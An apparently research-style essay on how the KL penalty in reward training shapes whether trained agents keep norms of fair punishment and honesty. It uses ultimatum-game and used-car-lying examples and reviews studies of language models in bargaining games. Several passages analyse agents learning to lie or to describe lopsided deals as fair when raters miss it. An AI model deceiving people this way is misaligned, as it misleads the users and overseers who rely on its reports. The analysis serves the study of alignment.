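Suppose a proposer offers 2 out of 10 and the reference policy rejects this offer 60% of the time. Accepting pays the agent 2 and rejecting pays 0. The formula for the optimum gives a rejection rate of

0.6 / ( 0.6 + 0.4 · exp(2/β) )

The table also shows what the proposer can expect to earn from making this offer.

| Responder | Rejection rate | Proposer's average income from offering 2 |
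|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60% | 3.2 |
| Optimal policy, β = 4 | 48% | 4.2 |
| Optimal policy, β = 1 | 17% | 6.7 |
| Optimal policy, β = 0.5 | 3% | 7.8 |

The penalty discourages breaking the norm but does not forbid it. An agent that accepts every time has a KL divergence from the reference of −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92 nats at this decision. With β = 1, the penalty is 0.92 units and the average reward rises from 0.8 to 2, so abandoning the norm is better than keeping it. With β = 4, the penalty for the same change is 3.7 units, which outweighs the gain, but lowering the rejection rate from 60% to 48% is still worthwhile. At any finite β, the optimal rejection rate is below 60%.

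*Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) similarly weighs the reward from leaving the reference policy against the "statistical cost" of doing so, and looks for the β at which the two balance.

The optimal rejection rate also depends on the units of the reward. If the proposer offers 20 out of 100, accepting pays 20, and the rate with β = 4 falls from 48% to 1%. People would treat the two offers much more alike, since they respond mainly to the share. Designers can avoid this mismatch by rewarding the agent for its share of the total, but they still have to choose β.

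Fair offers depend partly on punishment, as the last column of the table shows. If responders always accept an even split, a proposer who offers 5 earns 5. Offering 2 earns less than 5 on average against the reference policy, but more than 5 against an agent trained with β = 1. It becomes the better choice once responders reject it less than 37.5% of the time, which happens when β is below about 2.2. Reward training can therefore make proposers less fair by making responders punish less, even if each agent's policy changes only moderately at first.

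The offer that would have earned proposers the most also differs between human societies. Henrich and colleagues calculated it from how often people in each population refused offers, and found it was 10% in eight populations and 50% in two.

### One lie at the right moment

Honesty often depends on a few decisions in a long conversation. Suppose the reference policy lies 5% of the time when a buyer asks whether a car has ever been in an accident. An agent that always lies at this point has a KL divergence of ln 20 ≈ 3 nats from the reference. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.3 units of reward, applied once per conversation, regardless of how much the agent gains by lying.

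The penalty for a lie increases as the lie becomes rarer under the reference policy, but only logarithmically. The last two columns of the table show how often the optimal policy lies when a lie earns 0.5 or 1 unit more reward than the truth.

| Reference policy lies | Divergence if the agent always lies | Charge at β = 0.1 | Lying rate, gain 0.5 | Lying rate, gain 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 20 | 3.0 nats | 0.30 | 89% | 99.9% |
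| 1 time in 1,000 | 6.9 nats | 0.69 | 13% | 96% |
| 1 time in 1,000,000 | 13.8 nats | 1.38 | 0.01% | 2% |

These settings are realistic, since OpenAI's news summarizer of 2019 also had a β of 0.1 and rewards on a similar scale.

The penalty is also larger for many small lies than for a single large one. An agent that tells 20 trivial lies in a conversation, each with a 5% chance under the reference policy, incurs a penalty of 6 units. An agent that tells one decisive lie with the same 5% chance incurs a penalty of 0.3. Most people would judge the second agent more harshly.

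### Four conditions for a norm to survive

Both examples follow from the odds formula for the optimal policy, which in logarithms reads

ln( π*(break) / π*(keep) ) = ln( π_ref(break) / π_ref(keep) ) + ( r(break) − r(keep) ) / β

where "break" and "keep" are the actions that violate and follow the norm. Each part of the equation can fail separately, which gives four conditions.

1. **The reference policy follows the norm in that situation.** Otherwise, the first term on the right already favours breaking it. The imitation model of Lewis and colleagues was too ready to compromise even before reward training, so a penalty toward it would have preserved its softness.
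2. **β is large compared with the gain from breaking the norm.** Cicero's bonus for human-like moves was usually worth less than one percentage point of score, too little to hold it to a promise once a betrayal looked profitable.
3. **Training partners react as people would.** The gain in the equation is the gain against the training partner. The frozen negotiator of 2017 gave in to repeated demands that made people walk away.
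4. **The norm shows in the actions that the penalty covers.** The speakers of Lazaridou and colleagues attached private meanings to true, fluent captions, which a comparison of message probabilities would not reveal.

The equation also gives the minimum β. To keep the rejection rate in the first example at 50% or more, the gain must be no more than ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 times β, so a gain of 2 requires a β of at least 4.9. To keep the rate of lying from exceeding 10% when the reference policy lies 5% of the time, the gain must stay below about 0.75 times β. The penalty must be set for the largest gain the agent can find, because a β that suits ordinary conversations may be far too small for one in which the agent can gain unusually much.

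Engineers can't easily raise β to preserve only fairness, because a weight high enough to keep rejections at 50% would also discourage better openings, clearer explanations and more efficient trades, unless those earned much more reward.

Whether a reference penalty preserves a norm matters only if breaking the norm increases reward. In Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Decoding fairness*, simulated players learned the ultimatum game by Q-learning without human data, using one table of estimates for proposing and another for responding. Fair splits became common when the players gave weight to both past experience and future rewards. The researchers conclude that reward-seeking is enough to explain fairness.

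That is a real objection to the idea that fairness has to come from imitation, but it applies only when future rounds matter. Rejecting an offer can bring better ones later if the same players keep meeting, but not in a single anonymous game. The simulated players also learned with each other, not with people, so their success doesn't show that they would share a human partner's view of which split is fair.

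Schank and Miller's simulations support the same conclusion. Their agents inherit a usual offer and a minimum acceptable offer, and reproduce by accumulating resources from the game. Generous offers evolved reliably only when agents lived in groups and had to wait a minimum time between births. Fairness can thus arise without anyone copying it, but this depends on details of the environment that a designer may not think to include.

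### When the reward is human approval

The first worked example assumes that the reward is the agent's own winnings. RLHF instead rewards raters' approval, which could change the result completely. If raters prefer an honest answer to a lie by one unit, the gain from lying is −1. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy lies in about two of every million answers, compared with one in 20 for the reference policy. Because the reward itself favors honesty in this case, the trained model can be more honest than the people who produced the data.

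*Reward Design with Language Models* (2023) tests a similar approach in the ultimatum game. A user gives ten examples of the decisions they want, such as refusing any share below 30% or below 60%. During training, a language model judges the agent's decisions, and its judgement is the reward. An agent trained this way can learn to refuse money without a human-trained reference policy, because refusing earns reward.

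This argument's weakness is that raters can reward only what they notice. If they miss the lie and prefer the more reassuring answer by half a unit, the formula gives a lying rate of 89%, as in the table above. OpenAI's 2019 summarizers had a related problem, since their raters seem to have used copied text as a quick sign of accuracy. A negotiator could learn to talk about fairness, apologize for its demands and describe a lopsided deal as a compromise. A rater who sees only the transcript may not know what the items were worth to each side.

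Raters also lose nothing when they read a refusal, while the person the model later bargains with does lose by one. When a model negotiates for a customer, a rater who takes the customer's side may even prefer the harder bargain. The spread in Henrich's data also suggests that a panel from one country could approve of a refusal that a panel elsewhere would consider senseless.

Costly punishment is probably the norm least likely to survive RLHF. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) argues that annotators favour cooperative and socially appropriate responses and would not endorse retaliation, although people often retaliate. The paper did not measure annotators' views, but the argument is plausible, because turning down money to hurt someone looks spiteful in a chat assistant. RLHF might then produce a model that makes fair offers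 and accepts unfair ones.

People usually reject low offers less often when they believe a computer made them, according to the research reviewed in *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability*. A model that makes greedy offers may therefore face less punishment than a greedy person would. A reference policy trained on games between people would not have learned this, but the model could learn it through further reward training against partners who know they face a machine.

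Training on approval seems to protect norms better than training on points when raters can see and endorse those norms, such as making an even offer or not stating an obvious falsehood. In those cases, the reward model preserves the norm more than the penalty does. The penalty matters more where the reward model misses a norm or scores it wrongly, but the two examples show that at common values of β, a moderate gain in reward outweighs it.

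### Language models in fairness games

Tests of finished chat models often find fair behaviour. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) used the dictator game, in which one player divides the money and the other has no say. The models often showed a strong preference for fairness, but the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) significantly affected how they divided the money. This suggests that their fairness is at least partly a response to how the task is described.

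An older comparison provides some evidence that post-training matters. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-3 models with and without instruction training. Larger instruction-trained models recommended more equal splits in the dictator game than smaller ones did, but the other models showed no such trend. Instruction training can include both imitation of written answers and reward training, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The largest instruction-trained model also changed its recommendations significantly when the prompt told it to act as a game theorist.

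Making fair offers and punishing unfair ones don't necessarily go together. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) measures how far several models depart from human norms in each role of the ultimatum game. GPT-4o came closest to people as a proposer, while the smallest model, a version of Llama 3.1, came closest in accepting offers. Responders' acceptances were closest to human norms when the prompt told the model to reason about both its own position and its partner's beliefs, and they departed significantly from those norms without such instructions.

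*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) studies punishment directly. The researchers used text to induce an emotion in the model, then asked it to accept or reject a range of unfair splits in the ultimatum game. Like people, most models rejected more offers after text that induced sadness or disgust than after neutral text. An instruction-trained Olmo model with 7 billion parameters was an exception. The researchers caution that the game is so widely studied that models may have learned its typical results from their training text.

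Another difficulty is that the model loses nothing by rejecting an offer in these tests, because the money is imaginary and no training follows. Oosterbeek and colleagues excluded experiments with hypothetical money from their meta-analysis to keep the studies comparable. A chat model that turns down an offer of 2 out of 10 has described or imitated costly punishment, but it has not shown that it would still refuse after training in which every refusal reduces its reward.

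*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a bargaining experiment, does include such training. It trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to haggle over prices. In one set-up, it trained only the buyer and kept the original model as the seller. The buyer's reward was its own normalized gain from the deal, or zero if there was no deal. The paper tested the buyer in four settings that differed in what each side knew, using about 320 matched scenarios per setting.

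The trained buyer outperformed the untrained model in every setting, by 0.095 to 0.374 in normalized utility. The largest gains, 0.341 and 0.374 with two training methods, came in the setting used for training. The smallest gains, in other settings, were roughly a quarter to a third as large, so much of what the buyer had learned was specific to its training conditions. The partner was a frozen model, as in 2017, so these figures don't show whether people would accept the same terms.

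### Predicting people before and after post-training

The largest comparison of models before and after post-training tests how well they predict people, not how they play. Shapira and colleagues collected 120 pairs of open models from 23 families. Each pair has a base model, trained only to predict text, and an aligned version, usually given supervised training followed by RLHF or direct preference optimization.

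The researchers gave both models the record of a game up to the point where a person had to decide. They then compared the probability each model gave to "accept" and "reject", or the equivalent choices, with what the person did. The 10,050 decisions came from four kinds of game:

- In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum that loses value each round, and both get nothing if they never agree.
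- In the price negotiation, a buyer and a seller alternate offers, and either can leave to trade with someone else at no profit.
- In the persuasion game, a seller who may know a product's quality recommends it, and the buyer decides over 20 rounds whether to buy.
- In two matrix games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, players choose between two actions for ten rounds.

A model won a comparison if its probabilities correlated more strongly with people's decisions. Each entry in the table gives the base models' wins, then the aligned models'. The totals vary because the researchers left out pairs in which neither model predicted people well or one model rarely gave a usable answer.

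| Game | Whole game | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 to 4 | 32 to 61 | 82 to 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 to 1 | 33 to 39 | 56 to 1 |
| Persuasion | 32 to 4 | 23 to 30 | 31 to 8 |
| Matrix games | 81 to 13 | – | – |

Base models won 213 of 235 comparisons. The gap was large in bargaining, where the median difference in correlation was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. Base models still won about five times as often when both models received the same prompt format, so the format did not cause the gap. Telling the models to take a fair-minded or selfish point of view didn't close it.

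The most informative result is that the post-trained models lost their advantage after the first round, once the players had a history with each other, which is when people start to reciprocate and retaliate. If post-training had simply damaged the models, they should have done worse from the start. Shapira and colleagues explain the reversal with the formula for the optimal penalized policy. Reward training multiplies the probability of approved behaviour, so behaviour that people show but annotators dislike becomes less likely.

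This fits the worked examples, but the experiment doesn't test the explanation directly. The aligned models differ from the base models in supervised training as well as reward training, and either could have narrowed their predictions. Some were trained with direct preference optimization instead of reinforcement learning. Long game records may also be unfamiliar to chat models, which could hurt their performance for other reasons. The researchers leave open whether the cause is difficulty in modelling the opponent, using the history or coping with novelty.

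In this argument, "normative" can mean following either the game-theoretic equilibrium or a social norm, and the difference matters for fairness. In a separate test on 2,416 one-shot games with two choices per player, aligned models beat base models by 57 to 14, and their predictions were closer to the equilibrium, with an average correlation of 0.41 compared with 0.28. In many games, the equilibrium is a reasonable guide to what people do. In the ultimatum game, though, the standard equilibrium prediction is that responders accept any positive amount, while the social norm is to refuse an insulting one. The one-shot test doesn't establish whether a shift toward "normative" behaviour is toward the equilibrium or the social norm.

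The results also provide little evidence about honesty. In the persuasion game, the models predicted whether a buyer would trust the seller, and no model had to choose between telling the truth and making a sale. A model's accuracy at predicting lies doesn't show whether it would lie itself. Similarly, a model that predicts retaliation badly might still punish unfair partners when it plays.

### The missing test of β

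No known experiment, in these studies or elsewhere, has varied β and measured the effect on offers, rejections or lies. Comparing released models can't isolate the penalty's effect on these norms, because developers change the data, the reward and the penalty together.

A fairly simple direct test would start with a reference policy trained on human ultimatum games, with enough low offers in the data to estimate how often people refuse each one. Researchers would then train copies of it, rewarding each for its own winnings, at several values of β with everything else fixed, and record how often each copy refuses each offer. A second set of copies, trained on raters' approval of the same decisions, would show how much the choice of reward matters. People would have to play against the trained agents for real money, some knowing that their partner is a program and some not.

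For the copies trained on winnings, the formula predicts that the log-odds of refusing a given offer will fall linearly as 1/β rises, at a rate equal to the amount the agent gains by accepting. If the copies refuse more often than that after thorough training, something other than the penalty is preserving the norm.
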